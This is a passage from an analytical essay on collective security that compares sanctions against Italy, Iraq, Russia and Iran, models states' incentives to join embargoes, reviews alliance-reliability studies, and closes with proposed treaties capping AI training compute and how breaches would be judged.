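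Suppose Russia exports 100 barrels at $80 and earns $8,000. A ban on services keeps 20 of them off the market, and the shortage raises the price to $110. Russia then earns $8,800 from the other 80, and every importer pays more. Under a $60 cap, Russia exports all 100 barrels and earns $6,000. It should prefer selling at the cap to leaving the oil in the ground, because $60 still covers its costs.

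Suppose Russia buys enough old tankers to carry 60 of the barrels without Western help and sells those for $75 each. If it sells the other 40 at the capped price, it earns $6,900 in total, and the cap has lost about half its effect.

Russia and its traders assembled a "shadow fleet" of tankers with obscure owners and insurers. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, a report from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, finds that sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60 percent of Russia's seaborne oil that month. Tankers owned or insured by companies in the G7 and allied countries still carried 37 percent.

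### Tighter rules, then waivers

In 2025 the coalition put more pressure on Russia's oil trade. The EU and Britain lowered the cap to $47.60 in September, and the EU adopted a formula to keep it 15 percent below the average market price. The United States did not join them, but in October it imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies.

In August 2025 President Trump also added a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods to penalise India for buying Russian oil, but he did not impose a similar penalty on China, which bought more. He dropped the tariff in February 2026 as part of a trade deal.

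Then the American and Israeli war on Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. The United States responded to the shortage by temporarily lifting restrictions on Russian oil. Russia's oil revenue rose from $9.7 billion in February 2026 to $19 billion in March, according to International Energy Agency figures that Liboreiro quotes. Other producers could not fill the gap as they had in 1990, because the oil that might have replaced Russia's was stuck in the Gulf.

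The EU kept adding sanctions, but its members protected their own industries. In April it approved a complete ban on maritime services for Russian oil but put it on hold until the G7 agreed, because Greece and Malta feared losing business to other countries' shipping. It was more willing to act against Kyrgyzstan, which it suspected of passing goods on to Russia. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan had risen from €263 million in 2021 to €2.5 billion in 2024, and the EU banned sales of certain machine tools and radios there.

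In July Greece won permission for European ships to carry Russian liquefied gas to other continents for another year. Germany and Portugal objected to restrictions on Russian fish. *The EU's twenty-first sanctions package against Russia* (Rudnik and Wiśniewska, 2026) points out that Orbán had left power by then, so governments that had relied on Hungary's veto had to defend their interests openly. This suggests that Hungary's many vetoes had concealed reluctance among other EU governments. The same package froze the price cap at $44.10 for a year, because the formula would have raised it with the market price.

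The US Congress tried to make other countries stop buying Russian energy. A law that Trump signed in September would have imposed tariffs of up to 100 percent on goods from the five largest importers of Russian crude or gas. *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect* (Singh and Ward, 2026) reports that he waived the tariffs on 16 October, days before they were due. Fuel was already expensive and congressional elections were weeks away. A week before the waiver, OFAC's *General License No. 135* (2026), a US Treasury order, had allowed trade in Russian diesel until April 2027.

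Britain and the EU, by contrast, expanded their sanctions. On 12 November Britain said it had become the first country to sanction all ten of Russia's largest oil producers (Tsurkan, 2026, *UK says it's 1st country to target all of Russia's top 10*). Four days later the EU sanctioned another 113 people and organisations.

The table gives the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air's estimates of what Russia earned from all its fossil fuel exports. The figures are in current euros, and the centre revises them.

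| Period | Average earnings per day |
|---|---|
| First 100 days of the invasion, 2022 | €930 million |
| Third year, to February 2025 | about €660 million |
| Fourth year, to February 2026 | about €530 million |
| October 2026 | €754 million |

Lower world prices and sanctions both contributed to the decline up to February 2026. The recovery came largely from higher prices, since revenue rose 14 percent between September and October while export volumes hardly changed. China spent €10.7 billion on Russian fuels in October and India spent €6.4 billion, the most for each country in data going back to January 2022. Together they provided nearly three-quarters of Russia's earnings.

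Wickenden also estimates that a fully enforced $30 cap would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue that month by 25 percent, a serious loss that would still have left Russia about €10 billion. Ukrainian drones have had a more visible effect on exports of refined products. Tuapse, once Russia's fourth-largest port for these exports, has shipped none since August 2026.

In early December 2026 Russia was still attacking Kyiv daily. American-led talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November had ended without a breakthrough. The parties had set no date for another round, according to Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026). Britain and France accused Russia of stalling. *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Putin meant to fight on at least until the end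 of winter.

### Did volunteers do more than the League?

Supporters of the coalition can reply that it imposed larger costs on Russia than the League ever imposed on Italy, without any treaty requiring it to. This is true in absolute terms. League members' purchases from Italy were down by roughly $300 million in today's money in January 1936, while in 2022 the coalition froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves within days. But Russia's economy is far larger than Italy's was, so it is better to compare the costs relative to the size of each economy.

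| | The League and Italy | The coalition and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Governments taking part | 52 | about 45 |
| Central bank reserves | No freeze; Italy spent 44 percent of its gold in ten months | Freeze on nearly half |
| Oil | No ban | EU ban on seaborne crude after nine months |
| Target's foreign trade | Nearly halved within five months of the trade bans | About 9 percent lower in 2024 than in 2021 |
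| Help for the victim | End of arms bans, but no loan | About €267 billion in aid by the end of 2024, half of it military |

The League's sanctions damaged Italy's trade much more than the sanctions over Ukraine damaged Russia's. Russian exports rose by a fifth in 2022, to $592 billion, because the invasion pushed up energy prices. They fell to $425 billion the next year, but by then China and India were buying what Europe had given up. Germany and the United States could not replace as much of Italy's lost trade, because its silk and fruit were easy to do without. League members could stop buying from Italy at little risk to themselves, whereas a sudden loss of Russian oil would have hurt every importer.

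The sanctions on Russia go further than the League's sanctions on Italy in finance and duration. The League never froze or seized Italy's reserves, and its trade bans lasted eight months. Sanctions on Russia have lasted more than four and a half years, long enough for the effects of even partial restrictions on technology and credit to accumulate. In the first quarter of 2026 Russia ran a budget deficit of $60 billion, more than it had planned.

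The largest difference from Abyssinia is probably the aid Ukraine received. Its supporters paid for much of its defence, and its army was still fighting in the war's fifth year, while Abyssinia's was beaten much sooner. These supporters feared a world war, as the UN's founders had, and were careful not to send their own troops into battle, but they found they could help a great deal without doing so.

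### Iran: sanctions that return by themselves

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and ended its earlier sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto a new resolution. The negotiators therefore designed a procedure known as "snapback":

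1. A party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance by Iran.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopts none, the old sanctions apply again.

A veto can normally block sanctions, but under this procedure it could only help restore them. To protect Iran, a permanent member needed nine votes in the Council and no veto from the other four.

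The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use snapback in 2020. Most Council members replied that it had no right to do so because it was no longer a party. Iran meanwhile far exceeded the agreed limits on uranium enrichment, and restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began the snapback process by notifying the Council. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but were not satisfied with its response.

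On 19 September only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later the same four supported a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay, which also failed. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. They covered arms, missile and nuclear technology and the assets of listed people and companies, and let states inspect suspicious cargo. They did not forbid countries to buy Iran's oil, so China, Iran's main customer, could keep buying it without breaking them, although doing so would still break American sanctions.

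### Russia and China reject the trigger

Russia and China said the notification had no legal effect. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves by failing to deliver its economic benefits, and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. They also held that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, taking the matter off the Council's agenda.

The expiry argument depends on the others, because paragraph 9 of Resolution 2231 cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. The procedural argument is stronger. The resolution requires only a notification, but the deal attached to it requires the parties to try to settle the dispute first. The Europeans answered that they had begun that process in January 2020. No court has ruled on this, and the Council cannot settle it because each side can veto the other's interpretation.

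The sanctions did have some effect as law. The EU restored its own measures within two days. Turkey had refused to impose sanctions on Russia without a UN decision, but it froze the assets of listed Iranians within days of the UN sanctions' return. The lack of a UN decision had therefore been a real reason for Turkey's refusal. China had long said that it recognised only sanctions the Council had approved, but it rejected these even though the Council, including China, had unanimously approved the procedure that restored them.

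Under Article 16 of the League Covenant, each member decided for itself whether another had broken the Covenant. Snapback removed the equivalent decision for Iran, since UN sanctions could return without other governments agreeing that Iran had broken the nuclear deal. Governments could still dispute whether a state had used the procedure properly, and Russia and China maintained that none had.

Russia and China could also keep the UN from checking who complied with the sanctions on Iran. In October 2025 CNN reported, citing intelligence sources, that China had shipped Iran about 2,000 tons of a chemical used to make missile fuel since the sanctions returned. Judging whether such shipments broke the sanctions was a job for a panel of experts. On 9 September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, referred Iran to the Council. The next day Russia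 and China opposed an effort to revive the committee that supervises the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

A week later they vetoed an American proposal, supported by eleven members, to extend the panel's mandate. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that the Russian delegation denied there was any legal basis even for holding the meeting. Snapback had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not their monitoring. Russia had similarly vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea in 2024. Kenyon (2026) points out in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* that the North Korea panel had documented Russia's own violations.

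European governments now want a snapback for Russia. Nowakowsky (2026), in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*, describes a plan to lift EU sanctions gradually if Russia keeps to a peace agreement and to restore them at once if it does not. This could work better than the version for Iran, because it would operate within the EU, whose members accept the same courts and have carried out most of the sanctions they agreed on. It could also spare them another round of seeking unanimity, in which Greece or Hungary might again hold out for an exemption. But it would not bind China or India, which buy most of Russia's fuel, or the United States, which has already begun to relax its own restrictions.

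## What the cases share, where they differ, and why duties to punish go unmet

The table compares the seven cases. "Who had to join" lists the states without which enforcement had little chance of working.

| Case | Was the breach clear? | Who had to join | Cost to them | Outside suppliers | Time to act | Did a great power lead? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchuria, 1931–33 | Mostly, though Japan pleaded self-defence | United States, British Empire | Lost trade, risk of war with Japan | Untested, as no embargo began | 17 months to a verdict, no sanctions | No | Japan kept Manchuria |
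| Abyssinia, 1935–36 | Yes | Britain, France and, for oil, the United States | Lost trade, risk of war with Italy | United States, Germany | Four days to a verdict, six weeks to trade bans | Britain, reluctantly | Italy conquered Abyssinia |
| Korea, 1950–53 | Yes | United States | A major war | Soviet Union | Two days | United States | South Korea survived |
| Rhodesia, 1965–79 | Yes | South Africa, Portugal | Lost trade, and a precedent South Africa feared | South Africa, Portugal | 13 months to binding sanctions | Britain, but without an invasion | Majority rule, mainly because of a guerrilla war |
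| Kuwait, 1990–91 | Yes | Saudi Arabia, Turkey, United States | Lost trade, risk of attack, some compensation | Almost none | Four days | United States | Near-total embargo, then a war that freed Kuwait |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Yes | EU, United States, China, India | Dearer energy | China, and India as a customer | Days for finance, nine months for the EU oil ban | United States, at first | War continues |
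| Iran, since 2025 | Iran exceeded the limits, but the powers disputed the procedure | Russia, China | Lost trade with a partner | Russia, China | 30 days | Britain, France and Germany | Sanctions back in law, but Russia and China reject them |

In most of these cases, governments had little doubt about who had broken the rules, so confusion about the aggressor explains little of the difference in results. Legal duty also explains little, as the comparison of Rhodesia with Iraq showed. A quick decision was not enough either, because the League condemned Italy as fast as the Security Council imposed its embargo on Iraq.

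Other states drove back an invader only in Korea and Kuwait. The United States led both times and was ready to fight. North Korea had a large outside supplier and still failed, so outside suppliers probably do much more to weaken an embargo than to weaken a military response. American leadership was one of several favourable conditions over Kuwait, where the Council also acted quickly, the neighbours received aid, and the pipelines were easy to close. Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of so many conditions, or to establish that a great power's leadership alone decides the outcome.

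### When joining makes no difference

A simple model shows how some of these conditions work together. Suppose *n* states must each decide whether to join an embargo on Ardia, the invader in the earlier examples, without knowing what the others will do. The embargo works if at least *k* states join. If it works, every state, including those that stayed out, gains *b* from being safer. A state that joins loses *c*, which covers lost trade and added risk, even if the embargo fails.

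If fewer than *k* − 1 of the other states join, the embargo fails whatever this state does. If *k* or more join, it works without this state's help. The state's decision changes the result only when exactly *k* − 1 others join, and only then is the state pivotal. It should therefore join only if:

(chance of being pivotal) × *b* > *c*

Suppose an embargo succeeds only if at least six of ten states join. Each state gains 5 if the embargo succeeds and loses 2 if it joins. Suppose also that nine of the states each have an independent, even chance of joining. The tenth state's decision changes the outcome only if exactly five of the others join, which happens in 126 of the 512 equally likely combinations, or about 25% of the time. Joining therefore adds about 1.2 (5 × 126/512) to the state's expected gain, which is less than the 2 it would lose, so it stays out. If all ten reason this way, the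 embargo fails, although each would have come out 3 ahead if all had joined.

More confidence that the others will join does not solve the problem. If each of the nine has a 90 percent chance of joining, the chance that exactly five join, making the tenth state pivotal, is below 1 percent, because the embargo will almost certainly succeed anyway. If each has a 20 percent chance, it is below 2 percent, because the embargo will almost certainly fail. The tenth state needs at least a 40 percent chance of being pivotal to justify the cost, but if the other nine are all equally likely to join, that chance cannot exceed about 26 percent.

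The result changes if six particular states know that the embargo depends on all of them. Each is then certain to be pivotal if the other five join, so it gives up 2 to gain 5. The embargo works, even though the other four states benefit without contributing. Something like this happened in August 1990, when Turkey and Saudi Arabia could see that only they could close their pipelines. A promise by every state to act against every aggressor can be weaker than an understanding about which few states have to do what.

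### When two states need each other

Now suppose that only two states matter and the embargo needs both, so each is pivotal whenever the other joins. With the same numbers, a state should join if it thinks the other's chance of joining is above 0.4, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. If each expects the other to join, both join and each is 3 better off. If each expects the other to stay out, both stay out, and neither would gain by joining alone.

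Britain and the United States were in roughly this position over Manchuria. If Sir John Simon had put the chance of an American embargo at 20 percent, Britain's expected benefit from joining would have been 1, against a burden of 2. Stimson gave an assurance that Washington would not obstruct League sanctions, but he had not offered to join them, so the assurance did little to raise that estimate.

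A government can break the deadlock by committing itself first, in a way it cannot easily reverse. The partner then knows that its own decision will determine the outcome. The United States did this when it sent troops to Saudi Arabia in August 1990. Hoare's speech in September 1935 was a weaker commitment, because he made British action depend on everyone else sharing the risks.

### Outside suppliers, unequal costs and bystanders

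An outside supplier makes an embargo less likely to work even if every necessary state joins. Suppose the two states' embargo now has an even chance of success. Joining is worth half as much, so each state should join only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will. If the chance of success falls below 40 percent, neither should join even if it is certain that the other will. British ministers who opposed an oil embargo in February 1936 could argue this way, given the experts' doubts about American oil.

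States also face different costs. Suppose an embargo's success is worth 5 to each of two states, but joining costs one of them 1 and its more exposed neighbour 6. The neighbour will refuse, even though together they would gain 10 at a cost of 7. If the first state pays its neighbour 2, their costs become 3 and 4, and both are better off with the embargo than without it. The League's Proposal V promised help of this kind but set no amounts. The aid that richer countries organised for Turkey, Egypt and Jordan in 1990 came much closer to such a payment.

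Members could instead penalise states that stay out. In the ten-state example, joining would bring the undecided state an expected net loss of just under 0.8, so a penalty of 0.8 would persuade it to join. But if all the others were sure to join, its choice would no longer affect the outcome, and only a penalty above 2 would keep it from dropping out.

A member that imposes a tariff on a state for staying out of an embargo hurts its own importers and may start a new quarrel, while every member shares the benefit of a stronger embargo. Each member would therefore prefer that another impose the penalty. This second-order free-riding is why Austria and Hungary went unpunished for refusing to join the sanctions on Italy in 1935, and South Africa for trading with Rhodesia.

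A single powerful state can sometimes punish a bystander alone, as the United States did with its tariff on India in 2025. But it spared China, and Trump later waived the wider tariffs Congress had ordered. Punishing a bystander is expensive when it is too important a trading partner to lose.

### What the model leaves out

If this were the whole explanation, there would have been much less enforcement. Haiti joined the sanctions on Italy, as did many other small countries, though it could not have expected its trade to decide whether the sanctions worked. In Korea, countries other than the United States and South Korea supplied only about one ground soldier in twenty, and few of them can have thought that their battalion would decide the war.

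This account leaves out reputation. Most governments that sent troops to Korea had reasons to want American goodwill, which went to those that took part whether or not their troops were decisive. States also deal with one another for decades, so one that helps today may hope for help later, as Haiti's delegate did when he warned that his country might be the next victim. But repeated dealings can also weaken enforcement, as they did when seven smaller European states made their future obedience to Article 16 depend on how others behaved.

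The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker and leaves out domestic opinion. Suppose voters will punish a government for staying out, and the government values avoiding that punishment at 1. The net cost of joining then falls from 2 to 1, so the 0.25 chance of being pivotal is enough for it to join. The Peace Ballot and the outcry over the Hoare–Laval plan put this kind of pressure on British ministers.

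Rivalry can discourage a state from joining an embargo. A state that gives up a market may mind the lost trade less than seeing a rival take it over. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argues that states compare their gains with those of others because wealth can become military power. If he is right, an embargo hurts a member more when its competitors stay out, even if its own sales fall by the same amount.

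### Claude's conditions and Mearsheimer's doubts

As a realist, Mearsheimer thinks states cannot rely on anyone else for their safety and so have to watch the balance of power. He draws heavily on Inis Claude, a political scientist who sympathised with collective security but doubted that it could work. As Mearsheimer quotes him, Claude thought the system needed the great majority of states to be committed to peace, an aggressor that was almost alone, and governments that trusted the system to be effective and impartial. In 1992 Claude wrote that some thirty years earlier he had stopped regarding collective security as a serious possibility.

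Iraq came closest to Claude's lonely aggressor, since the Security Council unanimously rejected its annexation of Kuwait. Italy had the support of a few small states in 1935, but Britain's larger difficulty was having to consider Germany and Japan as well. Mearsheimer suggests that a collective security system could probably handle at most two aggressive major powers, and might struggle even then. Korea is an exception, because the Soviet Union and later China backed the North. An aggressor's isolation may therefore matter less when a great power is willing to fight it.

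Claude's requirement of trust is harder to meet. Under collective security, a state has to renounce conquest, treat an attack on any country as an attack on itself, and believe that other states will do the same. Mearsheimer objects that the theory never explains how governments learn to believe this. If one neglects its own defences and help does not come, it may not survive to learn from the mistake. He lists nine requirements that he thinks states will often fail to meet, and the cases support some of them better than others:

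- **Sharing the burden.** States will try to pass the cost to one another, as Britain and the United States did over Manchuria.
- **Acting against friends.** Austria would not penalise Italy, and China has gone on buying Russian oil.
- **Giving up the right to decide.** Most League members wanted to judge breaches for themselves, and the permanent members of the Security Council kept a veto.
- **Fighting to stop war.** People who hate war enough to renounce it may be unwilling to use force against an aggressor. The British Cabinet wanted to uphold the Covenant in 1935 but would not risk a war with Italy.
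- **Letting local wars spread.** States may prefer to contain a distant conflict, as Mearsheimer says the West did in the former Yugoslavia. Britain's caution over the Suez Canal fits this well.
- **Responding quickly.** He points out that the United States took more than six months to assemble the coalition that freed Kuwait. That is true of the army, but the embargo took four days.
- **Identifying the aggressor.** This was difficult in 1914, but much less so in these seven cases.
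- **Treating all conquest as wrong.** Mearsheimer defends Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1979 because it removed Pol Pot's murderous government. None of the invaders in the table had a comparable excuse.
- **Overcoming old enmities.** He doubts that other Europeans would trust Germany and Russia to keep order. Distrust between Moscow and the West did keep the Security Council from getting its own forces, though this was a current rivalry more than an old grudge.

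Mearsheimer finds the historical record just as discouraging. He counts six serious tests of the League in the 1930s and says it failed all of them. Besides Manchuria and Abyssinia, these were the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay, Japan's wider invasion of China in 1937, Germany's march into the Rhineland, and the Soviet attack on Finland. He grants that the League had some success in the 1920s, when it settled a dispute between Finland and Sweden over the Aaland Islands and helped get foreign troops out of Albania. But France kept the League from even considering the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923.

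He also says that the Cold War prevented any serious test of the UN, which leaves out Korea. Counting Korea would not weaken his argument much, because the United States did most of the fighting among the outside powers. The evidence supports a narrower claim better than his general one: joint action has sometimes worked against weaker states when the great powers agreed, but sanctions did not make Japan, Italy or Russia give up what they had taken.

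Some critics go further and call collective security redundant. American Foreign Relations argues that if the powers agree enough to make the system work, they hardly need it. Mearsheimer considers a similar criticism unfair, because the system is meant to deal with the few states that do not accept the peace. The events of 1990 support him, since Iraq invaded Kuwait even though the permanent members were getting on unusually well.

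### Could the duty make wars bigger?

In *Systems for Peace or Causes of War?*, Betts (1992) warned that a duty to act against every aggressor can turn a war between two states into a war between one of them and all the other members.

The cases offer little direct evidence that this has happened. The Korean War did grow much larger, but China intervened after the Americans had gone beyond repelling the original attack and advanced north. No government in the table fought a wider war only because a general treaty obliged it to. This is partly because governments kept their freedom to refuse, so Betts's warning has never been fully tested.

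Fear of a wider war kept Britain from closing the Suez Canal, made the founders of the UN accept the veto, and has kept Ukraine's supporters from sending their own troops to fight.

A limited war can also lead to another. After seizing Manchuria, Japan went on to invade the rest of China, so League members' restraint in 1931 did not keep the peace in East Asia for long. An embargo might not have prevented the later war either, since Japan might have fought sooner.

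### Would a concert do better?

Charles and Clifford Kupchan accepted many of the objections to universal duties but rejected the conclusion that states should return to balancing power on their own. They favoured a concert-based version of collective security, in which a small group of great powers would coordinate the response to aggression. They thought this would work better than unregulated balancing, even if it fell well short of Claude's ideal. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, places them among several writers who, after the Cold War, proposed something like the Concert of Europe.

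Mearsheimer replied that a concert differs from collective security. The members of a concert co-operate while this suits their interests and the balance of power among them, and they may divide smaller countries into spheres of influence. He thinks concerts usually last only a few years, although the one that followed the Napoleonic Wars influenced the great powers for decades.

Concerts may also depend on unusual circumstances. Jervis (1985), in *From Balance to Concert*, found that they tend to appear after large wars against a state that tried to dominate the others, because such wars make co-operation more attractive. The scholar Earl Ravenal, quoted in Lagon's *The Illusions of Collective Security*, was more sceptical. He said that the victors in such a war are briefly united and agree to label the defeated powers the aggressors, which can produce collective security or merely the illusion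 of it.

How the victors treat the loser may affect how long a postwar settlement lasts. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Case for Collective Security in Europe After the War in Ukraine* points out that the settlements after 1815 and 1945 included the defeated side and lasted better than those after 1918 and 1989. Four settlements are little evidence, and the 1945 settlement is hard to compare with the others because Germany and Japan were occupied.

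The UN already combines a great-power concert with collective security, since the permanent members of the Security Council resemble a concert and the Charter's promises extend to everyone. According to *The False Premise of Realism* (Ruggie, 1995), a reply to Mearsheimer, President Roosevelt first imagined four great powers acting as regional policemen, but adopted a hybrid design because he thought Americans would support only a worldwide organisation.

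Kuwait is the best evidence for the Kupchans' argument, because the five permanent members consulted, none blocked the embargo, and it then bound almost every other state. The same arrangement could do nothing over Ukraine because the aggressor, Russia, was one of the five. The Kupchans could fairly answer that a duty on every state to punish aggression would not have restrained Russia either.

The Hoare–Laval plan is a more awkward case for arguments in favour of a great-power concert. Britain and France consulted each other and coordinated, but they tried to end the war by offering Italy much of Abyssinia's territory. A small state may reasonably prefer a concert to no help at all, but it can't assume that the great powers will put its independence ahead of their relations with one another.

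### How often allies keep their promises

In *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support*, a column for Foreign Policy, Walt (2025) defines collective security more broadly than Claude does, including arms control between rivals and alliances against a common threat. He thinks that even these more modest arrangements are not very effective and are becoming less so.

Alliances should have some advantages over duties that bind every state. An alliance of two or three states has fewer members to wait for, each member's action is more likely to decide the outcome, and the members usually share an enemy. Researchers have tried to measure how often allies keep their promises by finding wars in which an alliance's terms applied and checking what its members did.

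Their results vary widely. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reviews the main studies. In the 1980s Sabrosky, and separately Siverson and King, found that most states did not join their allies in war. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, reached a much more favourable result. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended their approach to 2003 in a 2018 study and found less reliability again. The newest estimate comes from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*

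| Study | Period | Share of tested commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27 percent |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | 23 percent |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | 74.5 percent |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | 50 percent |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–2003 | 41 percent |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | About two-thirds |

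Much of the jump from the early figures to 74.5 percent comes from checking what the treaties required. Sabrosky and the other early researchers asked whether a state had joined its ally's war. Leeds and colleagues asked whether it had done what it promised, since many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions and some require no fighting. The American commitment under the Southeast Asia treaty covered only communist aggression, so it did not oblige the United States to defend Pakistan against India in 1971. A state that promised to stay neutral and did so also counts as reliable, which makes the average higher than the rate for promises to fight.

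Allies also seem to have been less reliable after 1945. Storm's figures for the Berkemeier and Fuhrmann data imply that allies honoured 36 of the 59 defence commitments tested before 1945 (61 percent), but only 6 of the 43 tested from 1945 to 2003 (14 percent). The Cato Institute (2023) cites what appears to be the same study, but gives the rates as 66 percent before the Second World War and 22 percent after it. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members. But they trace the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases, so it may not be a good guide to alliances in general.

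Researchers also disagree about what counts as help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann require an ally to take part in the war, which they define as sending at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 people in battle. Supplying weapons does not count. By this standard, the United States has not kept a single alliance commitment since 1945. Storm objects that most of the United States' bilateral treaties require it only to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", without specifying war. The United States also could not have fully passed one of the tests, because it had defence commitments to both El Salvador and Honduras when they fought each other in 1969.

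The League's record also depends on which definition is used. In 1935, 93 percent of the members other than Italy and Abyssinia accepted at least the arms ban. None sent soldiers to defend Abyssinia, so under Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's definition the rate would be zero. For Korea, where 16 UN members sent fighting units, it would be 27 percent. Even the least favourable alliance studies find that states sometimes fight for their allies. Under universal duties, states have readily accepted small economic losses, but few have gone to war unless a great power led or they had some interest of their own.

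Part of the alliances' advantage comes from promising less. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds find in *Careful Commitments* that democracies are more likely to agree to consult one another than to promise in advance to fight. They argue that democratic leaders expect severe consequences for breaking their word, so they avoid promises they may not be able to keep. League members, by contrast, accepted a broad duty in 1919 and spent the next two years finding ways to narrow it.

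Time also weakens commitments. Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) again finds that allies honour about 75 percent of their commitments, and that changes in military strength since the treaty was signed are among the best predictors of violations. Good Authority's *Allies can't rely on America like they used to* describes a 2009 study that found leaders were less likely to honour a treaty if they relied on different supporters from the leader who signed it, although this did not hold for democracies. States can renegotiate an alliance when circumstances change, but a universal duty is much harder to revise because so many governments have to agree. The League's 1921 amendments on sanctions never came into force.

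### Attacks that never happened

All these figures come from wars that took place. If a government expects an alliance to hold, it may decide not to attack, so the most successful promises are the least likely to be tested and to appear in the data.

Suppose members would honour 80 out of 100 alliances and break the other 20. Potential attackers can partly tell which are reliable, so they challenge one in twenty of the reliable alliances and half of the unreliable ones. Allies then honour 4 of the challenged alliances and break 10. A researcher looking only at these 14 cases would find that allies had honoured 29 percent of their commitments, although 80 percent of all the alliances were reliable.

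Some evidence suggests that attackers do choose this way. Johnson and Wolford's *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* finds that unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets. Wars have also tested a smaller share of defence alliances since 1945. By Storm's count, the share fell from 53 percent of those active between 1816 and 1944 to 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003. Only 5 of 19 American defence alliances were tested in the later period. NATO is not among the five because the data cover wars between states, and its members invoked their defence clause only after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

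However, a lack of attacks does not prove that an alliance deterred anyone, because there may have been nobody who wanted to attack. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler point out that alliances in peaceful regions are seldom called on and so are seldom broken. They think this makes democracies look like better allies than they are.

The table of collective security cases has the same bias, since it contains only states that broke the rules despite the risk of punishment. A government that dropped an invasion plan because it feared sanctions would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. The legal scholar Devika Hovell argues that asking only why collective security fails can miss more useful questions, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Hovell on Theories of Collective Security* (2026). Here, it would help to know which governments considered an attack, what they expected other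 states to do, and why they changed their minds. Historians would have to look for answers in the records of countries that stayed at peace.

The League may have deterred some small states, which had seen Greece give way in 1925, but a large hidden effect on great powers is much harder to believe. Italy shipped an army to East Africa for most of 1935 in full view of the other members, who had ample time to warn it, and still invaded Abyssinia.

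## Plans for joint action against states that break AI limits

No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. Several researchers have proposed such limits, and their plans have to deal with states that agree to the limits and then break them, or that refuse to join and build what the limits forbid. Like the drafters of the League Covenant, these researchers must settle who will act against such a state and why anyone would accept the losses that acting could bring.

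The strictest plans aim to prevent superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, because their proponents fear that nobody could control it. Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. More computation has generally produced more capable models. Large training runs need thousands of expensive chips, so governments can try to measure and cap the computation they use, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

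*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP beforehand, while smaller runs would need no approval. Some 2025 models already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, including China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times that much computation. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

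The draft also restricts research, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10²⁴ run with about a ninth of the computation, and the limit would be largely ineffective.

### Who would judge a breach

Under the draft, a member that suspects another of cheating notifies the suspected state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaint can go to an Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger measures.

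The Council takes such decisions by consensus, and the draft does not exclude the vote of an accused member. The United States or China could therefore block a finding against itself, as Japan did under Article 11 of the Covenant. Either could also block a "challenge inspection", a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. Other members could join the Council's debates by invitation but could not vote. The two powers could amend the treaty for everyone by agreeing between themselves.

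*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was closer to the UN model but had no veto. It gave the council 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states, and let it decide most questions by majority, so the other members could have outvoted an accused power. In the later text, Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that no agreement can work without both the United States and China, and that a treaty is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to agree. They allow for more members later.

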